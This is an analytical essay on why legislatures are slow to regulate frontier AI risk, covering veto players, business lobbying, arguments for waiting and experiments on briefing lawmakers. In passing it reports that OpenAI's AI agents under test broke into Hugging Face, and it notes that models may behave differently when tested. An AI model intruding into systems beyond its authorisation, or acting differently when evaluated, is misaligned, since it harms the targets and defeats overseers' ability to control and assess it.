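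Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* for a worldwide ban on developing AI further towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky, who has warned about the subject for more than two decades, thinks nobody can solve the problem by stopping alone. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the AI company he runs, Google would replace him. If Google itself gave up AI, its researchers would go elsewhere. People in a country that banned AI could still be killed by a superintelligence built in another. He contrasts this with climate change, where closing one coal plant makes the world slightly less warm. He thinks stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only slightly delay the same outcome.

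If Yudkowsky is right, a national law would do almost nothing for safety unless it helped bring about an international one, so a politician who accepts his whole argument has a new reason not to support a national law. His proposed treaty would put the specialised chips needed for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Governments could then see whether others were complying, and would be prepared to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike if diplomacy failed.

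He takes hope from nuclear non-proliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on parts of it despite their hostility, because neither country's leaders expected to do well in a nuclear war. That looks like an assurance game. But everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, and the non-proliferation treaty let the two superpowers keep their own arsenals. An AI ban would require the leading countries to stop their own work because of a danger that many of their leaders still doubt.

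Rivalry also explains only some kinds of inaction. It may stop a government from slowing its own companies, but requiring those companies to report serious incidents slows them little, and screening DNA orders doesn't slow them at all. The EU and several American states have passed frontier AI rules without waiting for China.

### How many people can stop a law

Others may still block a politician who decides to act. Political scientists use the term *veto players*, from Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), for the people or bodies that must agree to a change. Changing a law in Greece requires a vote of its single-chamber parliament. In the United States, it requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

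A bill in Congress might face six stages: a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, agreement on a common text, and the president's signature. In a rough model where the stages are independent and the bill has the same chance of passing each one, its overall chance is that figure raised to the sixth power.

| Stages | 70% chance at each | 80% chance at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 34% | 51% |
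| 6 | 12% | 26% |

A bill can therefore be likely to fail even when most people at every stage favour it. Committees that compete for control of AI policy add more stages. The table also shows that persuasion is effective if it reaches people at every stage, since raising the chance of approval at each of six stages from 70 to 80 per cent more than doubles the chance of passage. Making one committee certain to approve, while the other five stages stay at 70 per cent, raises the chance of passage only from 12 to 17 per cent.

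Real stages are not independent. The same party may control several of them, and a bill that passes the House easily probably has support in the Senate too, so the multiplication exaggerates the difficulty. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) uses a different model, in which each player accepts only changes that bring the law closer to what that player wants.

For example, AI laws could be placed on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban), with current law at 2. A House that wants 6 will accept anything between 2 and 10. A Senate that wants 4 will accept anything between 2 and 6, and a president who wants 3 will accept anything between 2 and 4. All three can agree only on a law between 2 and 4. If the president wanted 1, no stricter law could pass, however keen the House was.

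In this example, the Senate makes no difference. Its position is between those of the House and the president, so it will accept any change they both accept. Tsebelis says the outer players "absorb" the one in the middle. Counting veto players can mislead because the difficulty of changing policy depends on how far apart they are.

His best practical example comes from Europe. Until 1987, the Council of Ministers, which decides on European laws, in effect required unanimity, so any national government could block a proposal. The Single European Act let governments decide many matters by qualified majority instead. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The timing fits his theory, though governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably also wanted the laws.

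The number of veto players does not explain well which governments have acted on frontier AI. Tsebelis counts a British-style parliament with a single-party majority as having one veto player, so Britain should find it easiest to change its laws. Yet Britain has no binding framework for frontier AI, while the EU has one in its AI Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments. Having few veto players makes it easier for ministers to act but does not make them want to.

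American experience is more mixed. Like the federal government, California, New York and Illinois each have two legislative chambers and an executive who can veto bills, but Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in each state when it passed its law. Tsebelis would expect that to help, although governors can still veto bills from their own party. Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026 and passed no frontier AI law. Democrats could block most bills in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, and President Trump had also rejected binding guardrails. Either obstacle would have been enough to stop a strict bill, so it is unclear which mattered more.

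Delay can also spoil a bill that nobody blocks, because AI may change while legislators negotiate. Bengio and colleagues cite rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so a model under the threshold may be more capable than the drafters expected. Legislators must then start again or pass an outdated bill.

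Tsebelis does not call any of this good or bad, because whether change should be easy depends on whether one likes the current law. The veto players who can stop Congress from passing a safety law can also stop it from overriding the states' laws, and they would make a federal safety law hard to repeal.

### Whether belief would change the incentives

A politician who expected a catastrophe before the next election would have a strong reason to prevent it, so incentives partly depend on beliefs. If Tiller considers only election votes, she supports the law once she puts the chance of catastrophe above 12 per cent. But if the disaster could kill her and her children, the law would also cut their chance of dying in the next two years by 2 percentage points. Few parents would accept that extra risk to protect two points of the vote. Even if her vote on the law had only a one-in-twenty chance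 of being decisive, supporting it would cut their chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points, which is still a large risk to a child.

This objection weakens the electoral argument most when the feared disaster is near and would kill the politician too. It weakens it less if the danger is decades away or is a biological attack that she expects to kill other people. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* answers that AI risk is highly complicated, that top researchers disagree about how dangerous it is, and that politicians know less than researchers and hear more from lobbyists. That may well be true, but it means that politicians' incentives are weak partly because they do not believe the argument, which is what the complexity explanation predicts.

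An online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, supports this reading. In June 2025, an AI policy adviser told them that most members of Congress did not seem to believe companies that said they were trying to build superintelligence. Policymakers in Washington often assumed that the companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry assumed that regulation would fix the problem. Google's chief executive, for instance, called the risk "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally against it. Legislators who think engineers have the risk under control may ignore it even without an electoral motive. These impressions come from meetings before the incidents of 2026, and Congress may have become less sceptical since.

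Incentives can also shape beliefs. Yudkowsky thinks opponents of regulation find the danger hard to understand because misunderstanding it is politically convenient. He also claims that the AI industry selects for founders who cannot see the difficulties, because anyone who could be talked out of optimism would not be running an AI company. Some people surely reason this way, but he gives no way to distinguish them from people who considered his argument and found it weak. An opponent could just as easily say that safety campaigners believe in the danger because their careers depend on it.

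Persuading someone has the least effect when no one person's action can change the outcome. A convinced citizen still gets almost nothing back from her $20, a convinced president may still race if he expects China to, and a convinced senator cannot vote on a bill that a committee chair refuses to schedule. To overcome those obstacles, advocates would have to persuade many people at about the same time, and each would need to know that the others had been persuaded too.

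## Two further views: complexity serves organised interests, and caution is justified

Complexity and incentives may work together. A company can more easily stop a safety bill that is hard to understand, because voters pay little attention and legislators need help that the company can provide. Another view is that governments are slow because the case for acting is still weak, and that they are right to wait.

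### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how managers in several rich countries influence the rules on takeovers and executive pay. He attributed their power to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and much less to campaign donations. He wrote that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen, 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*).

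When voters are not paying attention to an issue, a minister needs the industry's knowledge to write workable rules and has little reason to acquire her own. She may pass the problem to a committee of experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Once voters care, companies have to compete for influence with everyone else who wants a say, and a politician who sides with them may lose her seat. Understanding Society's book review *Quiet politics* (2011) gives conflicts of interest at accounting firms as an example of a dull, technical subject that suddenly drew public attention.

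Executive pay in Switzerland followed this course. The airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and the public learned how much managers earned even when they failed. Campaigners started a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006, and 67.9 per cent of voters approved it in 2013 despite business opposition. In the United States, Mark Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs. But the issues that unite American business are often ones voters already notice, so Smith's result is little evidence of what happens on issues they don't notice.

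Morgan and Ibsen add that more technical issues are less likely to attract public attention. Complexity would therefore help companies both by making legislators depend on them and by making voters less likely to pay attention.

Companies can still win when the public is paying attention. Swiss business groups defeated an inheritance tax by warning that it would drive away investment, and German banks won looser capital requirements by persuading other firms and trade unions that strict ones would reduce lending to small businesses. Low public attention also doesn't always favour companies, because specialist officials too have most power when few people are watching and can use it to resist business, as Simstich (2025) points out in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*.

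Companies may also disagree among themselves. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that large technology companies now pursue their own political aims, whereas firms once worked through associations. Acting separately can weaken them. When British banks realised after the financial crisis that the government would impose reforms, each fought for its own exemptions and neglected their shared interests. Legislators who want AI safety rules could use Anthropic's support for mandatory testing to exploit a similar division among AI companies.

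### Lobbying as free labour

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Neither changing minds nor buying votes is a convincing explanation, since these legislators need little persuading and donations are small. In one study it cites, farm groups swayed votes on the 1985 farm bill with extra donations of only about $180.

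On this view, legislators lack time more than opinions. They care about many issues and have few staff. Lobbyists give them research, speeches, draft amendments and advice on how colleagues will vote, which lets them do more of what they already wanted to do.

Suppose Joan Tiller's office has 100 hours a week, and she wants a tenth of its work to be on AI. If a lobbyist gives her research that would have taken her staff ten hours, she has the equivalent of 110 hours, so AI gets 11 and everything else gets 99. The ten hours of help have added only one hour of work on AI. The same help would add five hours for a colleague who devotes half her office's time to AI, raising the total from 50 to 55, so lobbyists do best by helping their strongest allies.

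The lobbyist could instead offer an hour of help for every hour that Tiller's staff spend on AI. If they still spend 10 hours, AI gets 20 hours of work. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this matching grant, because only the legislator can propose the amendment or bargain with her colleagues.

Opponents of a bill can use the same method. An AI company's lobbyist can supply a sceptical senator with technical objections and weakening amendments, and the senator needs this help more when the subject is difficult. A staffer can write a speech about a new public holiday unaided, but few could draft an amendment on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The better-staffed side can therefore get more done without bribing anyone or changing anyone's mind.

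That side could be public interest groups rather than the companies. Hall and Deardorff expect legislators to welcome such groups even when they have no donations or votes to offer, because good research is useful in itself. Complexity would then favour whoever can afford experts. The theory also makes the complexity explanation harder to test. If a safety group briefs a friendly office and the office introduces a bill, the briefing may have worked by saving the staff a month of drafting, without improving anyone's understanding.

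### Manufactured doubt

Companies can also benefit from keeping a question open. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation by making well-established science look unsettled. A company can do this without winning the scientific argument if it has a few dissenters with good credentials and journalists give them as much space as the majority. A legislator who cannot judge the evidence will then see a dispute and wait for the experts to resolve it.

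Clara Heinrich's *Beyond formal politics* describes a broader kind of influence that she calls "epistemic business power". Companies use it to shape what policymakers, experts, journalists and the public believe, including which issues they think deserve attention.

The idea of manufactured doubt does not fit the dispute about AI well. Scientists have not settled how likely loss of control is, many of the doubters have no money at stake, and company executives such as Amodei have issued some of the best-known warnings. But commercial motives are easy to find. In July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for defending software. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models, which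 anyone can download and run.

But the alliance had a point, because Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. To show that companies were manufacturing doubt, critics would need evidence, such as internal documents, that the companies promoted objections they knew to be false.

### When complexity should matter most

If complexity works by making legislators depend on companies, it should hold back a bill most when voters are inattentive. Suppose a safety bill has a 60 per cent chance of passing if legislators follow the voters and a 10 per cent chance if they follow the companies. How far they follow the companies depends on the bill's difficulty (d) and its salience (s), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

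weight on companies = d × (1 − s)

chance of passing = 60% − 50% × weight on companies

| | Easy bill (d = 0.2) | Difficult bill (d = 0.8) | Cost of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few voters care (s = 0.1) | 51% | 24% | 27 points |
| Most voters care (s = 0.9) | 59% | 56% | 3 points |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern distinguishes this view from the other two. If difficulty were an obstacle by itself, it should matter about as much after a public outcry as before, because an outcry doesn't make the subject easier. If incentives explained everything, easy and difficult bills should do about equally well at any level of public attention, provided the same interests were at stake.

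The prediction fails if companies win over the public, as the Swiss business groups and German banks did. It also depends on voters caring about the right issue. Anger about data centres could lead to a moratorium on building them without making the testing of models any less obscure.

### The case for waiting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay published by AI as Normal Technology, that governments cannot rely on any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A reliable estimate of 10 per cent would make the danger an overwhelming priority.

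Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids by combining data on small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

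Track records cannot show which forecasters to believe about rare dangers. If one forecaster always gave the correct probability and another did the same but never went below 1 per cent, the second would greatly exaggerate the rarest dangers. Yet their scores would barely differ, because they would disagree on only a few events and each disagreement would have little effect. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

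They add that a democratic government needs reasons that sceptical citizens could accept before it restricts what people may do. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, instead recommends measures that would help whether the danger is large or small, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think limiting powerful AI to a few companies would increase the danger, because a flaw in one widely used model would then expose everyone who relied on it.

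One reader of the first essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. Their argument about uncertainty is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement, but a much weaker reason to assume that the true figure is close to zero.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, takes the prospect of superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that haste will lock in bad rules. He thinks light regulation is safer because he doubts the American government's competence and motives. The Knight essay gives an example of a bad early rule. If a law labels all AI in hiring or insurance "high-risk", it treats software that reads scanned forms the same as software that rejects applicants, and companies then organise themselves around the wrong categories. Veto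 points would make such a law hard to repeal, although Colorado soon replaced its AI Act.

After the November 2026 midterm elections, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government with the executive power to shut down a dangerous model can also shut down one whose answers it dislikes. Cato believes the White House has already used its discretion over AI unfairly, including against Anthropic. It would accept a narrow safety law that required the government to prove its case to a judge, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Cato praises a draft by Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

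That definition is clear for harm that has already happened. Before a release, however, a judge would have to decide whether a model might contribute to 50 deaths, and experts would disagree about that, as they do now. Cato's safeguards could prevent abuse of the law, but they wouldn't make that question easier to answer.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, industries and habits have grown around it and change is expensive. Open models can reach this second stage within days, because governments cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

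The dilemma supports acting early as much as it supports waiting. Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this could mean laws that expire unless legislators renew them, or caution about releases that nobody can undo.

### When waiting pays

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real, in which case it would do 100 units of harm. Government rules would prevent all of that harm but lose 15 units of benefits. Adopting the rules now would therefore mean a loss of 15 units, compared with an average loss of 20 from never acting.

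The government could also wait a year and adopt the rules only if tests reveal the danger. If the danger is real, there is a 10 per cent chance that the harm happens during that year. With tests that detect a real danger 90 per cent of the time, the expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × [0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 100)] = 6.2

This is much less than 15, so waiting is better. Most of the saving comes from the 80 per cent chance that the danger is not real, in which case the government never needs the rules. The result changes if the tests are poor or the rules are cheap.

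| Rules | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting, tests detect 90% | Cost of waiting, tests detect 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, costing 15 | 15 | 6.2 | 16.9 |
| Light, costing 2 | 2 | 4.1 | 16.5 |

Waiting is a bad choice when tests are likely to miss the danger, and they are more likely to miss it if models behave differently when tested. It is also a bad choice when rules cost little, even if the tests are good. The second row is based on the optimistic assumption that light rules would work as well as strict ones, but a light rule that prevented only a tenth of the harm would still be worth its cost of 2.

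The result can reverse if Ball's worry is right. If a hasty strict law prevented only half the harm and legislators could not improve it later, the loss from acting now would be 15 + 0.2 × 50 = 25, and waiting would be better even with poor tests. The case for early action therefore depends on legislators being able to write a tolerable law now or fix a bad one later.

Waiting also brings evidence only if somebody reveals it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public knew of the Hugging Face attack only because the two companies chose to disclose it. She wrote that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required them to tell even the government. People who favour waiting therefore have a strong reason to support mandatory incident reports, and Narayanan and Kapoor do support them.

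### Did extinction arguments get too much attention?

Some critics reject the premise that governments were slow to hear AI safety arguments. Few campaigns get from an open letter to an international summit in eight months, as the campaign for AI safety did in 2023. In March, an open letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments and raised the prospect of losing control of civilisation. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. By November, world leaders were discussing AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States were setting up AI safety institutes.

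In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch attribute this attention partly to money and access. Their organisation investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They report that the funder Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research. Its technology fellowship also placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich was one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

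A funded fellow is a legislative subsidy of the kind Hall and Deardorff describe. In their theory, funders help people who already agree with them, so the placement may have added to Heinrich's work on AI without changing his opinions. The placement shows that safety funders had access to an important office, but not that Heinrich owed his role to them.

Müller and Spielkamp also think extinction arguments benefit AI companies. A company can present itself as responsible by studying a remote catastrophe, while discrimination, surveillance and data centres' heavy water use get less scrutiny. They object in particular to calculations that multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, and the figure grows without limit if it includes future generations. By this reasoning, preventing extinction would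 always take priority over addressing present injustices, even if the 1 per cent estimate had little basis.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) notes that policymakers moved away from extinction risk at the Paris summit in February 2025, and supports the shift on the grounds that other harms were more urgent. It argued that AI companies were not close to building a system that could threaten people and that there was plenty of time to solve the problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year after the commentary appeared. The attack was far from a threat to humanity, but it makes it harder to be confident that such systems are a long way off.

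The critics are right that the highest level of government heard the arguments quickly, but this access did not lead to a federal law. Policy uptake was fast at first and then slowed.

It is less clear that present harms lost out. The EU's newest provisions deal with present harms, and few of the submissions to the UN's dialogue raised loss of control. Some measures, such as incident reporting, would help with both kinds of harm. But legislators have limited time, and nobody knows what they would have done about discrimination or surveillance if they had heard less about extinction.

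### Where the views disagree

Several of these views can be partly right at once. A company might exploit the complexity of a bill that legislators also have good reasons to delay. The answers to seven factual questions would show how much weight each view deserves.

| Question | "Yes" favours | "No" favours |
|---|---|---|
| Do legislators act more often after someone explains the argument to them? | The complexity explanation | The incentive explanation |
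| Do governments with more technical experts pass rules sooner? | The complexity explanation | The incentive explanation |
| Do similar bills fail mainly where companies oppose them? | The incentive explanation | The complexity explanation, or justified caution |
| Does difficulty hold bills back less once voters are paying attention? | The view that complexity serves organised interests | The view that complexity is an obstacle in its own right |
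| Will clear evidence of danger reach governments before severe harm occurs? | Waiting | Acting early |
| Can legislators easily repair a bad early law? | Acting early | Waiting |
| Did concern about extinction delay action on present harms? | Critics of the extinction arguments | The view that governments can address both |

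## Whether explaining AI risk changes what legislators do

If technical complexity is what makes governments slow to act, legislators should act differently once somebody explains the problem to them. Political scientists have tested this in experiments on American state legislators, one of which covered AI policy but not catastrophic risk. The campaign group ControlAI has briefed British parliamentarians on catastrophic risk, but it had no comparison group to show what they would have done without the briefings.

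### Getting legislators' attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories or expert information do more to engage legislators. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails told a story about AI, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, gave only some background on the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics.

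One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick a flattering result afterwards.

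Emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff consider the two equally effective, which surprised them because the field is so technical. Legislators of both parties responded as readily to emails about ethics as to those about economics.

These are relative increases, so their absolute size depends on how many control offices engaged. If 5 per cent did, a 34 per cent rise would add 17 offices per thousand, and if 20 per cent did, it would add 68.

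A click shows only that someone in the office began reading the argument. Joan Tiller's assistant might read about Robert Williams out of curiosity and never mention him to her. Some people may also have clicked because a story is more tempting than a think tank's website. Registration for the webinar is a fairer measure, because every office was invited to the same one. But even a legislator who attended may have voted as she would have otherwise, and people who clicked only because of a good story may be the hardest to persuade later.

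Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage. That fits the complexity explanation, because these offices probably had the most to learn. Offices in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more, so having time to read an email may matter too.

A message can get legislators' attention without winning their support, and it can even reduce that support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) studied how stories affect state legislators and report that advocacy messages can undermine their support for early childcare policies. An AI safety group that chose its emails by click rate might therefore choose emails that reduce support.

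### Briefings that changed legislators' positions

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured something closer to a decision. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators organised around a shared interest in military veterans, in a Southern state that he does not name in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. For each of 76 members of a 99-member chamber, he chose four of 16 bills about veterans at random. He then met each member individually and went through a short report on each of their four bills.

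The reports were plain and technical. One was about a public scholarship that students lost once they had taken too many courses. Students training as military officers had to take extra courses, so they could lose two semesters of funding. The report explained the existing law, the problem, the bill's solution and the solution's cost of over $200,000 a year.

Zelizer then looked at which bills the members cosponsored by publicly adding their names in support. They cosponsored 8.1 per cent of the bills he had not discussed with them and 13.5 per cent of those he had, a rise of over 60 per cent. His briefings produced about 16 extra signatures from 76 legislators. He infers that lack of information was preventing about 40 per cent of the cosponsorships that better-informed members would have made.

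Better information also made members more critical. One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough to anger powerful lobbyists, and Zelizer's report on it was negative. Among members he had not briefed on this bill, 93 per cent voted for it, and support was about 17 percentage points lower among those he had briefed. But the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some of the briefed members may have withheld support over a flaw that no longer existed. The evidence is also weak because it comes from a single bill, which Zelizer picked out after the experiment.

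In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) found that the briefings had most effect on legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer estimated each member's inclination from how often they had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. At an average level of agreement, a briefing roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent, but at low levels it made little difference. Zelizer concludes that information polarised the legislature because it won over likely supporters but not likely opponents.

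If AI briefings work the same way, they could persuade Tiller, who already thinks the argument is probably true, to cosponsor the bill. They would do less to change the mind of a hostile committee chair, who might be the person blocking it.

Zelizer's subject also had few of the obstacles central to the incentive explanation. None of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists in the state represented veterans. Six of the 16 bills reached a vote of the whole House, and only the flawed one drew any votes against it. Most of the others failed because of their cost. The experiment therefore shows that a lack of information can hold legislators back even when hardly anyone opposes a bill, but not that information can overcome organised opposition. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous and divisive law such as Obamacare.

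### Hearing it from a colleague

Many of the members shared an office suite with a colleague, which let Zelizer study how information spreads. He repeated the experiment the next year with 81 legislators and 16 more bills, then combined the results. Some members received a briefing on a bill, some only had an officemate who did, and in some cases both officemates were briefed. The rises below are in percentage points, from a starting rate of about 10 per cent.

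| Who was assigned a briefing on the bill | Rise in cosponsorship |
|---|---|
| The legislator only | 4.5 |
| The officemate only | 3.5 |
| Both | 11.8 |

Briefing a legislator's colleague was almost 80 per cent as effective as briefing the legislator. Briefing both had a larger effect than the 8 points expected from adding the two separate effects. If the effects were simply additive, a result this large would occur by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. A briefed legislator may still be unsure whether to trust the briefing until a colleague reaches the same view.

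Members seem to have looked to their colleagues mainly when they had to make a decision. An officemate's briefing raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points for bills that reached a vote and by only 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. However, members chose their own offices and often shared them with friends from neighbouring districts, so a briefing might spread less between colleagues who had not chosen each other.

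In the second year, an advocate from a veterans' interest group, instead of Zelizer, briefed some of the members and had little effect. This is discouraging for AI safety campaigners, who also come from outside the legislature. But this was only one advocate, and another might have done better.

A third experiment suggests a way to reach opponents. New members from both parties met to discuss bills they had picked at random. Discussion raised support for those bills, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Members had usually been reluctant to back the other party's bills, even when their voting records were similar to the sponsor's, but discussion almost eliminated this reluctance. Private briefings had divided the legislature further, so AI safety groups might do better to bring legislators from both parties together than to brief them separately.

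Zelizer's briefings can be compared with Broockman and Kalla's doorstep conversations, which shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Cosponsorship is a yes-or-no decision, so the comparison needs an assumption about the opinions behind it. One possible assumption is that legislators' support for bills follows a bell curve and that they sign when it passes a certain level. On that assumption, the briefings moved support by about 0.3 standard deviations, nearly four times as much as the conversations. A shift of 0.08 would have raised cosponsorship only from 8.1 to 9.4 per cent.

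This comparison is rough because it involves different people and different subjects, but a legislator with no settled view on officer-training scholarships is probably easier to persuade than a voter with long-held opinions. AI risk was equally unfamiliar to most politicians in 2024, and they may become harder to persuade about it as the parties and industry take sides.

### What ControlAI achieved in Britain

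ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In late 2024 it began writing to British parliamentarians without introductions, offering them briefings and asking them to sign a statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It claims that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised.

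*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that ControlAI had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025 and that about a third had given their support. García Martínez led the briefings, and those attending included members of the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Between 80 and 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

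MPs and staffers had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that over 100 parliamentarians had signed one by February 2026. This is good evidence that politicians will not always dismiss such a claim as too strange to support in public.

lgonza (2026) and a co-author put the total at 125 as of 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and the conversion rate at about 48.5 per cent. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

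The 48.5 per cent figure excludes everyone who signed without a meeting or before one began, so it would be wrong to divide all 125 signatures by the 160 meetings and get 78 per cent. A rate of 48.5 per cent across 160 meetings accounts for about 78 signatures, which means roughly 47 people must have signed in some other way. Emails from constituents may have brought in between 5 and 10 of them.

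The conversion rate also rose over time. If 23 of the first 70 people signed, then 55 of the next 90, or about 61 per cent, must have signed to bring the total to 78 of 160. García Martínez says early supporters were hard to find because signing seemed riskier when few others had signed. After 40 or 50 had, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. This resembles Zelizer's finding about officemates.

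Other changes could also explain the rise. ControlAI's staff had more practice, and AI had become more capable and more prominent in the news. People introduced by a supporter are probably more sympathetic than those who answer an unexpected email. Some people may also have signed months after their briefing, which would make the first 70 look less receptive than they were.

### What the signatures leave open

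Nobody knows how many of these parliamentarians would have signed if ControlAI had asked them without first explaining the risks. Those who agree to spend 45 minutes on the dangers of AI are probably more worried about it than their colleagues, or more willing to sign things.

In a made-up example, 180 of 1,500 parliamentarians would sign if anyone asked. Those 180 accept 30 per cent of invitations to a briefing, and the other 1,320 accept 8 per cent. If ControlAI invited everyone once, it would meet 54 willing signatories and about 106 others. About 34 per cent of the people it met would sign, even if the briefings changed nobody's mind.

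This is an extreme case, and the briefings probably had some effect, since García Martínez reports that many of the parliamentarians knew almost nothing about the risk beforehand. According to lgonza and their co-author, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before the campaign. But people who had never heard of the risk could not have signed a statement about it, and a short email might have been enough to inform them. Some parliamentarians did sign without a briefing.

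If ControlAI's briefings moved parliamentarians only as much as Broockman and Kalla's conversations moved people, about 30 per cent would have had to be ready to sign beforehand for a third to sign afterwards. If the briefings were as persuasive as Zelizer's, about 23 per cent would have had to be ready. So unless ControlAI's briefings were much more persuasive than Zelizer's, many of those who signed were already close to agreeing.

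ControlAI could delay some briefings to test whether they lead parliamentarians to sign its statement. Of 100 parliamentarians who had accepted a meeting, it could brief half straight away and send the other half only the statement, with a briefing a month later. If nearly as many in the second half signed before their briefing as in the first half signed after theirs, ControlAI could save a lot of time by emailing the statement instead of holding briefings.

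### Understanding or trust

García Martínez describes several things that worked in meetings with parliamentarians, most of which do not depend on the listener following the technical argument. The first is citing authorities. When she says that AI could cause extinction, parliamentarians ask how, and she has to prove it, so she starts by showing them the names of the scientists and executives who have said so. They read down the list, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates is on it. She explains how companies develop AI only after that.

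Some parliamentarians suspect the executives of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez replies that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a reasonable answer about whom to believe, but it doesn't establish whether AI systems will escape control.

She also brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned. In the poll, 87 per cent of people said developers should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. Politicians learn from this that supporting regulation is unlikely to lose them votes, so this part of the briefing addresses their incentives rather than their understanding of AI.

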